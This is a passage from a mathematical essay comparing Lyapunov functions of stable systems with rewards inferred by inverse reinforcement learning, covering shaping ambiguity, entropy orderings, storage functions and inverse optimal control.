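Most of the proof is a rearrangement. The best policy of an agent with an entropy bonus satisfies λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − v(s), where Q(s, a) is the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Solving for the reward gives the formula. Cao and colleagues then check that v is the value function for this reward f by showing that v can be neither above nor below that value function in any state.

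Counting gives the same result. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The observer sees k probabilities in each state, but they add up to 1, so only n(k − 1) are independent in total. That leaves n free numbers, one for the value of each state.

Suppose that the agent in the two-state example stays in A 80% of the time and leaves B 80% of the time, and let λ be 1. Each row of this table gives a reward that produces exactly this behaviour:

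| Extra condition | Stay in A | Leave A | Stay in B | Leave B | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both values are 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| Values are 0 and 10 | −0.22 | −10.61 | −0.61 | 9.78 | 0 | 10 |
| Staying pays 0 | 0 | −13.86 | 0 | 13.86 | 2.23 | 16.09 |
| Leaving pays 0 | 0.73 | 0 | −0.73 | 0 | 9.53 | 8.80 |
| Reward depends only on the state, and B pays 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0 | 0 | 17.63 | 16.09 |

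When both values are 0, the reward is the logarithm of the policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this reward myopic because under it the agent gains nothing from looking ahead. Such a reward always exists, so we can explain any behaviour of an agent of this kind by saying that the agent likes behaving that way.

The formula also implies that rewards producing the same policy can differ only by shaping. Subtracting the formula for one such reward from the formula for another cancels the logarithms and leaves a difference of the form v(s) − γ · (expected v(s')), which is potential shaping with potential −v. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the current general statement, that two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by a shaping term. Kang credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar,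 who proved it in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice models, which economists use to infer preferences from sequences of decisions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend it to infinite sets of states and actions over a fixed number of steps. In that setting, the reward can also take any value on state-action pairs that occur with probability zero.

Economists and computer scientists explain the noise differently. In the economists' model, the agent always takes the action it likes best, but its tastes fluctuate in ways the observer can't see. In the computer scientists' model, the agent values variety for its own sake. Kang shows that, with suitable scaling, the two models predict exactly the same behaviour, so the observer also can't tell from the data which kind of agent produced it.

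Economists usually remove the freedom by fixing the reward of one action in every state, which Kang calls an anchor. In Kang's illustration, a manager decides when to replace bus engines. The researcher fixes the reward for replacing an engine in advance and infers the other rewards from the manager's decisions. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. The anchor adds information if the fixed reward is known to be correct, but if it is only a convention, the inferred rewards depend on which convention the researcher chose. In the table, for example, B is worth more than A if the reward for staying is set to 0, and less if the reward for leaving is set to 0.

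The table's last condition, that the reward depends only on the state, narrows down the reward further. Under it, the behaviour in the example fixes the reward up to an added constant, and the reward in A must be 1.54 higher than in B. Kang's theorem requires that, for every non-constant potential Φ, the shaping term Φ(s) − γ · (expected Φ(s')) differs between at least two actions in the same state. Otherwise the shaped reward would also depend only on the state, and the observer could not tell it from the original. In the example, the terms for staying in A and leaving A are equal only if Φ(A) = Φ(B), so only constant potentials keep the reward dependent on the state alone. The observer can therefore identify this kind of reward only because the agent can choose between actions that lead to different states.

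### Taking away the choices

A stable system has no alternatives to compare. We can treat it as an agent with one action in every state, which it takes with probability 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the formula of Cao and colleagues reduces to

f(s) = v(s) − γ · v(s')

where s' is now the only possible next state. The count of free numbers also changes. With k = 1, the observer learns n(k − 1) = 0 numbers about the reward, and all n remain free. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state no longer helps, because with a single action every shaping term depends only on the state. Any reward function whatever fits the behaviour.

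Now remove the discount by setting γ to 1. (Cao and colleagues need γ below 1 to keep totals finite, but a stable system can do without it if its running cost dies away fast enough.) Write the reward as a negative cost, f = −r, and the value as a negative total, v = −V. The formula becomes

r(s) = V(s) − V(s')

so the cost of a step is the amount by which V falls during it. In continuous time this is r = −V', the correspondence between running costs and Lyapunov functions. Choosing a Lyapunov function is the same kind of choice as choosing a value function in inverse reinforcement learning, made in a setting where behaviour gives no evidence about the reward.

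Unlike a value function, a Lyapunov function must have a running cost that is positive everywhere except at rest. Squared distance fails this test in the example system because its running cost would be 2x² − 8xy + 4y², which is −2 at (1, 1), equivalent to a reward of 2. Inverse reinforcement learning would still allow it, since a reward function can be positive in some states and negative in others.

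Discounting loosens the condition further. Suppose that a cost counts e^(−2t) times its face value if it arrives after time t. The discounted total V of a running cost r then satisfies r = 2V − V'. For V = x² + y² this gives

r = 4(x − y)² + 2y²

which is positive everywhere except at the origin. Squared distance is therefore the discounted future cost of a perfectly respectable running cost, although it rises along part of the orbit from (0, 1). It rises there because expensive states that were some way off, and so counted for little, are getting closer. A total future cost is sure to fall along every orbit only if nobody discounts it.

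| | Lyapunov function | Reward of an optimal agent | Reward of an agent with known noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the observer sees | The rule of motion, and so every orbit | The best actions in every state | The probability of every action in every state |
| What the observer assumes about the system | That it settles at the resting state | That it maximises discounted reward and could have acted otherwise | The same, plus the form and amount of the noise |
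| Trivial solution | A constant, which doesn't qualify because it never falls | Zero reward, which fits unless the observer knows that some actions are worse | The logarithm of the policy, which always fits |
| Sign | Lower is better, and the running cost must be positive | Higher is better, and rewards can have either sign | Higher is better, and rewards can have either sign |
| Size of the free class | One positive function of the state (the running cost) | Any function of the state, plus any large enough penalty for each action that isn't optimal | Any function of the state |

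Both ambiguities are harmless for the original uses of these functions. Any Lyapunov function proves stability, and any reward in the right class is enough to compute a good policy in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues make this the test of whether an ambiguity matters, as do Skalse and Abate (2024) in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The true reward is needed to find out what a person is after, but not to have a machine copy a behaviour.

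### Where the comparison breaks down

Reward inference depends on an assumption about how the agent turns a reward into actions. Skalse and Abate call this assumption a behavioural model, and note that a complete one for humans would amount to solving many of the main questions in psychology and artificial intelligence. The models in use are much simpler, and a wrong model can change the inferred reward.

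*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2025), by the same two researchers, gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, the benefit afterwards 30, and going home 0. The person discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by 1 + t, which fits human behaviour better than the usual multiplication by γᵗ. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys the membership. One step later, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so a person who reconsiders at each step goes home.

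An observer who assumes ordinary discounting, and that going home from anywhere is worth 0, would have to conclude that this person doesn't mind paying for memberships. Knowing the correct discounting doesn't solve the problem either. Skalse and Abate prove that if an agent discounts non-exponentially, its behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about its reward to identify the policy that would be optimal for it. Trying to infer the planner and the reward together leaves the reward even less determined, because many planner-reward pairs produce the same actions.

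A Lyapunov function avoids these problems because it involves no planner. Whether V decreases along the orbits depends only on V and the rule of motion, and we can check it with the chain rule. But without a planner, the system's behaviour doesn't support V in the way that an agent's choices can support a reward. If an agent stays at A when it could have left, and we have reason to think it is choosing, then its staying is evidence about what it prefers. The example system can move only one way from (0, 1), so its motion there cannot express a preference. Cao and colleagues show that observing an agent in several environments can narrow the class of rewards further, but this also relies on the agent having had choices.

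On the other hand, because V must fall along an orbit, all Lyapunov functions rank later states as better than earlier ones, whereas the value functions that fit an agent's choices can differ even on that. The agent that leaves B 80% of the time and stays in A 80% of the time fits a reward under which B is worth 10 and A is worth nothing, so it can be acting optimally while regularly moving from the better state to the worse one.

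## The view that only what all Lyapunov functions share is real

A system's Lyapunov functions all agree on some comparisons between states, and a cautious observer can treat those comparisons as the system's whole objective. On this view, choosing x² + 4y² over x² + 10y² is a convention, like choosing a zero meridian. Tokyo has a smaller longitude than New York if we count eastwards from Greenwich, and a larger one if we count eastwards from the middle of the Pacific. Nobody takes either ranking as a fact about the two cities, because it changes with the meridian while the angle between them stays the same.

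All the candidate sets of café prices had the same sum. Finding out how much a stable system's Lyapunov functions have in common takes a little work.

### A ranking along orbits only

All of a system's Lyapunov functions identify the same resting state and the same basin, and they all decrease along each orbit.

In the example system, x' = −x + 4y and y' = −2y, let u = x + 4y. Because y decays at twice the rate of u, the ratio u²/y stays constant along any orbit off the x axis. The ratio is 16 at both (0, 1) and (1, ¼), and u is positive at both, so one orbit passes through (0, 1) and then (1, ¼), and every Lyapunov function is lower at (1, ¼). At (0, 1.5) the ratio is 24, so no orbit connects that state to either of the others.

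The functions share no other comparisons, because reweighting the orbits can reverse any ranking of states on different orbits. The shared comparisons form a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. State q ranks below state p exactly when the system, started at p, later passes through q or comes to rest there.

This order is very sparse. The only states it can compare with (0, 1) lie on one curve or at its endpoint, the origin, so a state picked at random from a disc has probability zero of being comparable with (0, 1). Still, someone who knew only the full set of Lyapunov functions could use this order to recover every orbit and its direction, because two states lie on the same orbit exactly when all the functions rank them the same way.

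With more than one resting state, the functions don't even agree on which is the best. The system x' = x − x³ settles at 1 from any positive start and at −1 from any negative one. The function

V = x⁶/6 + x⁵/5 − x³/3 − x²/2

falls along every moving orbit, because its slope is (x³ − x)(x² + x + 1) and the second factor is always positive. It equals −0.47 at 1 and −0.20 at −1, which makes 1 the better outcome. Its mirror image, with −x in place of x, also falls along every moving orbit and makes −1 the better one. Each resting state is lowest in its own basin, and the shared order contains nothing further about the two.

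### One order in place of many entropies

The view is more useful in statistical physics, where people have long argued over which of many entropies to use. Gorban, Gorban and Judge (2010) developed it most fully, in *Entropy*.

Suppose that a crowd wanders among three rooms, and that each person in room j leaves for room i at a fixed rate qᵢⱼ, whatever they did before. This is a Markov chain in continuous time. The state of the system is the list of shares P = (p₁, p₂, p₃) of the crowd in each room, and each share changes by inflow minus outflow:

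pᵢ' = sum over the other rooms j of (qᵢⱼpⱼ − qⱼᵢpᵢ)

If people can get from every room to every other, the shares converge to an equilibrium P*. Write rᵢ = pᵢ/pᵢ* for how full room i is relative to its equilibrium share. An f-divergence from equilibrium is

D = sum over rooms i of pᵢ* f(rᵢ)

where f is any convex function, meaning one whose graph is bowl-shaped. Imre Csiszár and Tetsuzo Morimoto introduced these quantities independently in 1963. As Gorban and colleagues show, D changes at the rate

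D' = sum over pairs i, j of qᵢⱼpⱼ* [f(rᵢ) + f'(rᵢ)(rⱼ − rᵢ) − f(rⱼ)]

The first two terms in the bracket give the height at rⱼ of the tangent to the graph of f at rᵢ. A bowl-shaped graph never goes below its tangents, so the bracket is never positive and D never rises. If f has no straight stretches, D keeps falling until the shares reach equilibrium. The argument works for any rates, so D is a Lyapunov function for every chain of this kind with equilibrium P*.

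Squared distance from equilibrium does not have this property. Let the equilibrium be (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and the current shares (0.15, 0.70, 0.15), and suppose that people move almost only between rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 holds 1.5 times its equilibrium share and room 2 only 1.17 times, so people flow from room 1 into room 2. When the shares reach (0.14, 0.71, 0.15), the squared distance has risen from 0.0350 to 0.0362.

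That still leaves one Lyapunov function for every suitable f. Taking f(r) = r ln r gives relative entropy, and f(r) = (r − 1)² gives chi-squared, which statisticians use to test whether data fit a hypothesis. With an equilibrium of one third in each room, they give these values:

| Shares in the three rooms | Relative entropy | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.405 | 0.50 |
| (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) | 0.280 | 0.605 |
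| (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.148 | 0.32 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.069 | 0.14 |

Relative entropy puts (0.5, 0.5, 0) farther from equilibrium than (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), and chi-squared puts it nearer, because relative entropy gives less weight to a crowded room. Replacing r ln r with r ln r − r + 1 makes the two functions easier to compare and leaves the total unchanged, since the rᵢ average to 1. The term for an empty room is then 1 in both functions, but the term for a room with 2.1 times its share is 0.46 in relative entropy and 1.21 in chi-squared.

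Gorban and colleagues first try to narrow the field. They require a divergence to fall in every Markov process with the given equilibrium. They also require that some rescaling makes it a sum over rooms, and that some rescaling, possibly a different one, makes it add up when two independent systems are treated as one. They prove that, up to rescaling, only two families of smooth divergences qualify. One consists of mixtures of relative entropy with its reverse, which swaps the roles of P and P*. The other is the Cressie–Read family,

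D = [1/(λ(λ + 1))] · sum over rooms i of pᵢ(rᵢ^λ − 1)

with one member for each number λ. Relative entropy is the limit as λ goes to 0, and λ = 1 gives half of chi-squared, so the two functions that rank the distributions in opposite orders both survive. The ranking flips at a λ of about 0.58, and nothing in the requirements favours one side of that number.

They see no sufficient reason to call one entropy the best in general, so they propose not choosing one. Their Markov order ranks P above Q if one or more Markov processes with equilibrium P*, run in succession, turn P into Q. There are infinitely many such processes, but they prove that it is enough to consider exchanges between two rooms at a time, with people flowing from the relatively fuller room to the relatively emptier one. This is because every other process with the same equilibrium moves the shares in a direction that a combination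 of these exchanges could also produce.

Moving 0.15 of the crowd from room 1 to room 2 and 0.05 from room 1 to room 3 turns (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) into (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Moving 0.2 from room 2 to room 3 turns (0.5, 0.5, 0) into the same distribution. Both starting distributions therefore rank above (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but neither ranks above the other. With equal equilibrium shares, the fullest room can't gain people on balance, and the emptiest room can't lose them. The crowd therefore can't go from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), because the largest share would rise from 0.5 to 0.7. It can't go the other way either, because the smallest share would fall from 0.15 to 0.

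The Markov order is stricter than agreement among all the f-divergences, because it allows only gradual processes. The two would coincide if the process could move everybody at once, in discrete steps. Gorban and colleagues cite a theorem that all f-divergences rank P at least as far from equilibrium as Q exactly when a single random reshuffle that leaves the equilibrium unchanged turns P into Q. A gradual process cannot always make the same change. For example, every f-divergence puts (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) nearer to equilibrium than (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), but no gradual process leads from the second to the first. Room 2 would have to pass 0.5 on its way up, and at that moment no other room could be fuller, so there would be no net flow into it.

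They agree on this pair because of a symmetry. When the equilibrium shares are equal, an f-divergence does not depend on which room is crowded. A function that does depend on it can reverse the ranking. One example is chi-squared with 100(p₂ − 0.5)² added whenever room 2 holds more than half the crowd. The extra term can only fall, because a room with more than half the crowd is the fullest, so the total still falls in every gradual process. It equals 0.605 at (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) and 1.32 at (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). A claim about what all Lyapunov functions share must therefore cover every one of them, including those nobody has a use for, because agreement within a standard family can be an artefact of how people chose the family.

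A partial order can still do some of the work of an entropy. The main use of entropies in inference is to fill in a distribution from incomplete information, by picking the most random one that fits. Suppose that a spinner shows 1, 2 or 3, that it would be fair in the absence of other information, and that its long-run average is 2.5. The distributions that fit are

(a, 0.5 − 2a, 0.5 + a), with a between 0 and 0.25

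Relative entropy gives (0.116, 0.268, 0.616) and chi-squared gives (0.083, 0.333, 0.583). The Markov order instead rules out any distribution that some process could make more random without changing the average. If a is above 1/6, 2 is the least likely number, so moving equal amounts of probability to it from 1 and 3 evens out the distribution and keeps the average at 2.5. If a is at most 1/6, every permitted shift lowers the average. The Markov order therefore leaves the whole range from (0, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.167, 0.167, 0.667). This excludes only a third of the candidates, but the exclusion holds whichever entropy is used.

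The Markov order ranks so many pairs because it pools all the processes with one equilibrium. The more systems a function has to work for, the fewer functions qualify, and the more comparisons the remaining ones agree on. For a single chain with known rates, the shared order ranks two states only if the chain moves from one to the other. If all the rates are equal, the shares move in a straight line towards one third each, so the system never gets from (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). That chain has Lyapunov functions that rank the pair either way. An observer who learns the rates therefore has to withdraw most of the ranking, which makes the Markov order hard to read as the objective of one chain. It makes more sense as a definition of "more random", which is how Gorban and colleagues use it.

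### The shape of the level surfaces

The Lyapunov functions of one system also have level surfaces with something in common, which comparing two states would never reveal. A level surface is the set of all states at which a function takes a particular value. For x² + ky² the level surfaces are ellipses. With three variables they are surfaces, and with more they are the higher-dimensional counterparts of surfaces.

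Let V and W be two smooth Lyapunov functions of the same system that grow without limit in every direction. Because Lyapunov functions form a convex cone, the blend (1 − s)V + sW is also one for every s between 0 and 1. As s grows, a level surface of V deforms into one of W. The surface could pinch or tear only where the blend's gradient is zero, but the blend would stop decreasing there, which happens only at rest. The level surfaces of V and W therefore have the same smooth shape. Every orbit crosses each surface exactly once, so each point on a surface corresponds to one orbit, and sliding the points along their orbits matches one surface to the other.

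In the plane this tells us nothing new, because every smooth closed curve has the same smooth shape as a circle. To find out whether it ever matters, we have to study many systems together, as Kvalheim does. He studies the space of all functions that grow without limit and whose gradient is zero only at a single minimum. Each is a Lyapunov function for the system that follows its steepest descent.

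Adding Lyapunov functions from different systems can create a low point that neither function has alone. For example, 0.005x² + y² and 0.005x² + (y − x(1 − x))² each form a long valley that slopes gently down to the origin. One valley is straight and the other is curved, and their floors cross at x = 0 and x = 1. The sum of the two functions has a second low point near (0.98, 0.01), so a system that descends it could get stuck there instead of reaching the origin.

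Kvalheim proves that, except in dimensions four and five, any such function can be continuously deformed into any other through functions of the same kind. In three dimensions or fewer, the space of these functions has no holes of any sort. The same results hold for the stable systems themselves. If V decreases along the orbits of a system, it also decreases under any weighted average of that system's vector field and the steepest descent of V, so every stable system can change gradually into a steepest descent while staying stable.

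His proof requires the region inside a level surface to be smoothly equivalent to an ordinary ball. In the dimensions the proof covers, this follows from classical results and from Stephen Smale's and Grigori Perelman's work on the Poincaré conjecture, which concerns when a space that resembles a sphere is one. The argument fails for a system with five variables, where the level surfaces are four-dimensional.

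The difficulty lies in the word "smoothly". Two spaces are topologically the same if a continuous map with a continuous inverse matches their points one to one. They are smoothly the same if some such map and its inverse are both smooth. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) illustrates the difference with y = x³, a smooth map of the line to itself whose inverse, the cube root, has no finite slope at zero. Other maps of the line to itself are smooth in both directions, but a space could in principle match the sphere continuously and have no smooth match. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that this never happens for the four-dimensional sphere.

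Kvalheim shows that if his space of functions were connected in dimension five, the conjecture would be true. By a theorem of Morris Hirsch, any smooth four-dimensional space M that resembles the sphere in the sense of the conjecture is a level surface of some function V in this space of functions. If a continuous series of functions led from V to squared distance, the level surfaces would deform from M into an ordinary sphere without tearing, by the same reasoning as for blends, so M would be an ordinary sphere.

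When he wrote this, nobody knew whether the conjecture was true. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved it by constructing exotic spheres, which match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar reports that the proof checker Lean accepted a formal proof of the conjecture's negation. *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) reports two proofs. One follows a programme that Morrison helped to develop, and the other, which is the one in Lean, uses monopoles.

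It follows that the space of Lyapunov functions in dimension five falls into separate pieces, and so does the space of stable systems. Let M be an exotic sphere, let V be a function that has M as a level surface, and let the system follow the steepest descent of V. This five-variable system settles at the same point from every starting state. All its Lyapunov functions have level surfaces of the same smooth shape, so none of them has ordinary spheres as level surfaces. That rules out every quadratic Lyapunov function, because its level surfaces would be ellipsoids, and every convex one, because its level surfaces could be projected outwards from the low point onto an ordinary sphere. In a stable linear system, a suitable change of coordinates makes the distance from rest always fall, but no smooth change of coordinates does this here.

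Such systems are rare. If a system's linear approximation already settles, quadratic Lyapunov functions work near the resting state, and their ellipsoidal level sets determine the shape that all the system's Lyapunov functions share. Kvalheim proves that systems of this kind form a space without holes in every dimension. The exotic systems must therefore settle more slowly than exponentially, as x' = −x³ does. But they show that a system's Lyapunov functions can share more than their ranking of particular pairs of states. For some stable systems, none of the infinitely many functions that could be the objective is squared distance in any smooth coordinates.

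### Whether a partial order is enough

The shared order leaves out the comparisons people usually want an objective for. Suppose an engineer can start the example system at either (3, 0) or (0, 1.5) and wants to choose whichever serves the system's objective better. The shared order does not rank this pair, or almost any other. The engineer could already read the rankings it does give off the equations, since the order only redescribes the orbits. It would also be no use to the reviewer who wanted Flint's optimizing systems to come with a graded scale of states.

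When an agent's noise is known, all the rewards that fit its behavior agree on how much better one action is than another in the same state, even for actions the agent rarely takes. Accepting only what all the fitting rewards share therefore leaves a substantial preference here, but almost nothing without known noise.

A defender of the view can reply that there should be no answer. The system never faces a choice between (3, 0) and (0, 1.5), and it goes to the origin from both. If the engineer cares about time, (3, 0) is better, because the state comes within 0.1 of the origin after 3.4 units of time, compared with 4.1 from (0, 1.5). If the engineer wants the state to stay close to the origin throughout, (0, 1.5) is better, because the distance peaks at about 1.55 instead of 3. Both are good reasons, but writing one of them into a Lyapunov function and calling it the system's objective would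 only hide that it came from the engineer.

I find no flaw in this as an account of what the motion can show.

The claim that nothing else is real needs a further premise, because a quantity can exist without being identifiable. The café's receipts don't reveal the price of the coffee, but the owner may have one written down. Taken purely as mathematics, the example system consists only of its two equations, which don't rank (3, 0) against (0, 1.5). A physical device that obeys the same equations also has parts, and how those parts produce the motion could give a reason to prefer one function over the others, even though the motion alone does not.

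## The view that a mathematical construction picks the objective

There may be reasons to prefer one Lyapunov function to the rest even without examining how a device's parts work. Some Lyapunov functions measure something people want to know anyway, such as how much deviation is still to come, where the basin ends, or how much energy the system could give back. On this view, such a function has a better claim to be the objective than x² + 10y², which only proves stability.

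### Total future squared distance

For the example system, x' = −x + 4y and y' = −2y, the plainest candidate charges the squared distance from rest at every moment and adds up the charges over the whole future. Squared distance is not a Lyapunov function here, but its future total is. To find it, solve the Lyapunov equation with Q equal to the identity matrix, so that q₁ = q₃ = 1 and q₂ = 0. This gives a = 1/2, b = 2/3 and c = 4/3 + 1/4 = 19/12. The matrix P therefore has the entries 0.5, 0.667 and 1.583, and

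V = 0.5x² + 1.333xy + 1.583y²

The integral of x² + y² over time is 3.42 starting from (1, 1) and 0.75 starting from (1, −1), although both states are equally far from the origin. The magnitude of y decays identically from both and contributes 0.25 to each total, so the difference comes entirely from x. Starting from (1, 1), the positive y pushes x away from zero, so that x = 5e^(−t) − 4e^(−2t). This rises to 1.56 before it falls, and contributes 3.17. Starting from (1, −1), the negative y pulls x down, and x = 4e^(−2t) − 3e^(−t). This reaches zero after 0.29 units of time, falls to −0.56 and then returns towards zero, contributing only 0.50.

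This function also ranks the pair that the shared order leaves unranked. Its value is 4.5 at (3, 0) and 3.56 at (0, 1.5), and lower is better, so (0, 1.5) is the better state. The differences between values are meaningful too, because a state with twice the value will accumulate twice as much squared deviation.

### Functions that also find the basin

The example system's basin has no edge, but when a basin does have one, a total of this kind can locate it. Solutions of x' = −x + x³ settle at 0 if they start between −1 and 1, and run off to infinity if they start below −1 or above 1. Let φ be a running cost that stays positive away from rest, and let V be its future total. Orbits that start just inside the edge stay near it for a long time, so V grows without limit as the starting point approaches −1 or 1. In 1985 Anthony Vannelli and Mathukumalli Vidyasagar named a function with this property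 a maximal Lyapunov function.

*Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) puts their theorem next to Zubov's older one and points out that the two are equivalent. Zubov's function is W = 1 − e^(−V), and the chain rule turns V' = −φ into Zubov's equation:

W' = −φ · (1 − W)

W is 0 at rest, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the basin, and approaches 1 at the edge. With φ = 2x², the solutions are V = −ln(1 − x²) and W = x², and W reaches 1 exactly at the basin's edges, −1 and 1. Someone who doesn't know the basin can therefore find it by solving the equation for W. According to *Data-Driven Computational Methods for the Domain of Attraction and Zubov's Equation* (2021), a state belongs to the basin if and only if its value of W is below 1. No finite value of V marks the edge, and the bounded W is also easier to approximate by computer.

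The construction recovers the basin, but it doesn't determine a unique W. With φ = 2x², W is 0.25 at both 0.5 and −0.5. With φ = 2x² + x³, which is also positive away from rest, W is 0.29 at 0.5 and 0.21 at −0.5. Changing the plus to a minus swaps these two values. All three choices of φ give the same basin, but they rank 0.5 and −0.5 differently.

This input is explicit in the literature. *Learning Neural Maximal Lyapunov Functions on SO(n)* (2026), which applies Zubov's theorem to systems whose states include rotations, requires only that some positive definite φ exist. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) adds a second free function, which maps V into the range from 0 to 1. Changing this function, for instance from 1 − e^(−V) to the hyperbolic tangent of V, only rescales V. *Further Results on Lyapunov Functions and Domains of Attraction* extends the method to systems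 under outside disturbance by taking the largest total cost that any allowed disturbance could produce, so a cost function must again be given in advance.

*Data-Driven Domain of Attraction Estimation via Convergent Koopman-Zubov Approximation* (August 2026) proves a uniqueness theorem, but only for a given running cost. Its operator evaluates a function a fixed time later along the orbit and shrinks the result according to the running cost accumulated over that time. The operator leaves the function 1 − W, which equals e^(−V), unchanged, because the cost still to come is the cost over that time plus the cost after it. In the space of functions that the paper uses, every other unchanged function is a multiple of this one. Because the running cost is part of the operator, each running cost has its own unique function.

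### Storage in open systems

Jan Willems, a control theorist, generalised Lyapunov functions in 1972 to open systems, which exchange something with their surroundings. A supply rate w says how fast the surroundings deliver it, as a function of the system's input and output. A storage function S is a function of the state that never rises by more than the surroundings have delivered:

S(later state) − S(earlier state) ≤ total of w in between

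For an electrical circuit, w can be voltage times current, which is power. The energy stored in the circuit is then a storage function, because resistors turn the rest of the delivered energy into heat. Willems called a system dissipative if it has a storage function that is never negative.

Hughes and Branford (2021), in *Dissipativity, reciprocity and passive network synthesis*, review the 1972 theorems. Any weighted average of two storage functions is also a storage function, so they form a convex set. Unlike the cone of Lyapunov functions, this set can have a least and a greatest member. The least is the available storage, the most that the surroundings can extract when the system starts in a given state. The greatest is the required supply, the least that the surroundings must deliver to bring the system to that state from its state of lowest storage. If we set the storage in that lowest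 state to zero, every storage function lies between these two, because the surroundings can't extract more than the system holds or leave more in it than they delivered. Willems (2007), in *Dissipative Dynamical Systems*, calls the two functions "canonical".

A leaky capacitor shows how far apart they can be. Suppose that a capacitor of 1 farad leaks through a resistor of 8 ohms, and that a wire with a resistance of 1 ohm connects it to the outside. If z is the voltage across the capacitor and i the current flowing in, then z' = i − z/8, the voltage at the terminals is z + i, and the supply rate is (z + i)i. For ½pz² to be a storage function, we need

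pz(i − z/8) ≤ zi + i²

for every z and i. This holds exactly when (1 − p)² ≤ p/2, so p can be anything from ½ to 2. At 1 volt the capacitor holds 0.5 joules (p = 1). Of these, at most 0.25 can reach the terminals, because the leak and the wire waste the rest, and charging the capacitor from empty takes at least 1 joule for the same reason.

Willems proved that the two extremes coincide, leaving only one storage function, if the system loses nothing and the surroundings can drive it from its lowest state to any other and back. They can also coincide under weaker conditions. For example, if we remove the leak but keep the wire, p must be 1, because we can make the loss in the wire as small as we like by charging and discharging slowly enough.

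The example system has no input, which removes the bounds. As Willems explains, a Lyapunov function is a storage function for a system whose supply rate is zero. Nobody can extract anything from such a system, so its available storage is zero in every state. Nobody can move it from rest to (3, 0) either, so the supply needed to reach that state is infinite. Bounds of zero and infinity rule out no Lyapunov function. *Dissipativity of Uncontrollable Systems, Storage Functions, and Lyapunov Functions* finds that the set of storage functions is also unbounded when an input exists but cannot steer every part of the state. The two canonical functions are therefore informative only when somebody can act on the system.

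### Optimal control in reverse

Kalman's inverse problem starts from a system that somebody does act on. Let the state z follow z' = Az + BF, where F is a push chosen by a controller. A feedback law F = −Kz sets the push according to the state. Kalman asked whether every law that makes the system settle is the best one for some cost

∫₀^∞ (zᵀQz + FᵀRF) dt

in which the charge for the state is never negative and the charge for pushing is always positive.

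Not every stabilising law is optimal for a quadratic cost with no negative weights. Consider a cart on a frictionless track, with position p and speed s, whose speed changes at the rate F. The law F = −p − s brings it to rest at zero, but with R = 1, a cost that made this law optimal would need a weight of −1 on s², which rewards speed. For a law F = −k₁p − k₂s, the weight is k₂² − 2k₁, so a stabilising law is optimal only if it brakes hard enough that k₂² ≥ 2k₁. *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) gives Kalman's general characterisation, which for R = 1 is K = BᵀP, where P is a Lyapunov matrix of the controlled system and zᵀPz is the total cost from z.

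The example system could itself be a controlled one. Suppose that x' = −x + 4y and y' = F, and that the controller uses F = −2y. The condition K = BᵀP forces the total cost to be ax² + 2y² for some number a, and working backwards gives the running cost

2ax² − 8axy + 4y² + F²

The penalty on the state is never negative when a is between 0 and ½, so the same law is optimal for 4y² + F², for (x − 2y)² + F², and for every objective between them. At a = ½, the total is ½(x² + 4y²). Smaller positive values of a give y² more weight relative to x².

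Optimality therefore narrows the family x² + ky² from k > 2 to k ≥ 4. However, this bound depends on how y would behave without the controller, which can't be determined from the motion of the finished system. If y shrank at a rate equal to its size without any push, the law F = −y would produce the same motion, and the bound would be k ≥ 8/3. If y grew at that rate, the law would be F = −3y and the bound k ≥ 8. The points (3, 0) and (0, 1.5) tie at k = 4, so their order stays open only under the assumption that y shrinks by itself.

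Later work explains why so many costs fit. Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, study controllers that minimise a long-run average in discrete time, and prove that the charge for the state is in general not identifiable even when the observer knows the charge for pushing. In their example, which one can read as a cart, each step adds s to the position p and F to the speed s. A controller that pays p² + F² per step behaves exactly like one that pays

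p² + 2αps + αs² + F²

for small enough positive α. The extra terms equal α[(p + s)² − p²], which is α times the increase in squared position during the step. Over many steps these increases cancel except at the two ends, as in potential shaping. *On inverse optimal control via polynomial optimization* (2017) states the general form of this freedom, adding an arbitrary function to the total cost and adjusting the running cost by that function's rate of change.

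Some cost functions are unique up to scale under stronger conditions. Multiplying all the weights in a cost function by the same number never changes the control law, as Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* for controllers with a fixed deadline. They prove that an observer who knows the weights on the state, including those at the deadline, can recover the weights on the pushes if and only if the rows of K, one for each push, are linearly independent over the whole period. For instance, if one push were always twice another, the observer could not determine their separate weights.

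Jean and Maslovskaya (2024), in *Inverse optimal control problem in the non autonomous linear-quadratic case*, give the observer much more data, namely the best path between any two states in any length of time. They first replace each cost by an equivalent one of the form

(F + Kz)ᵀR(F + Kz)

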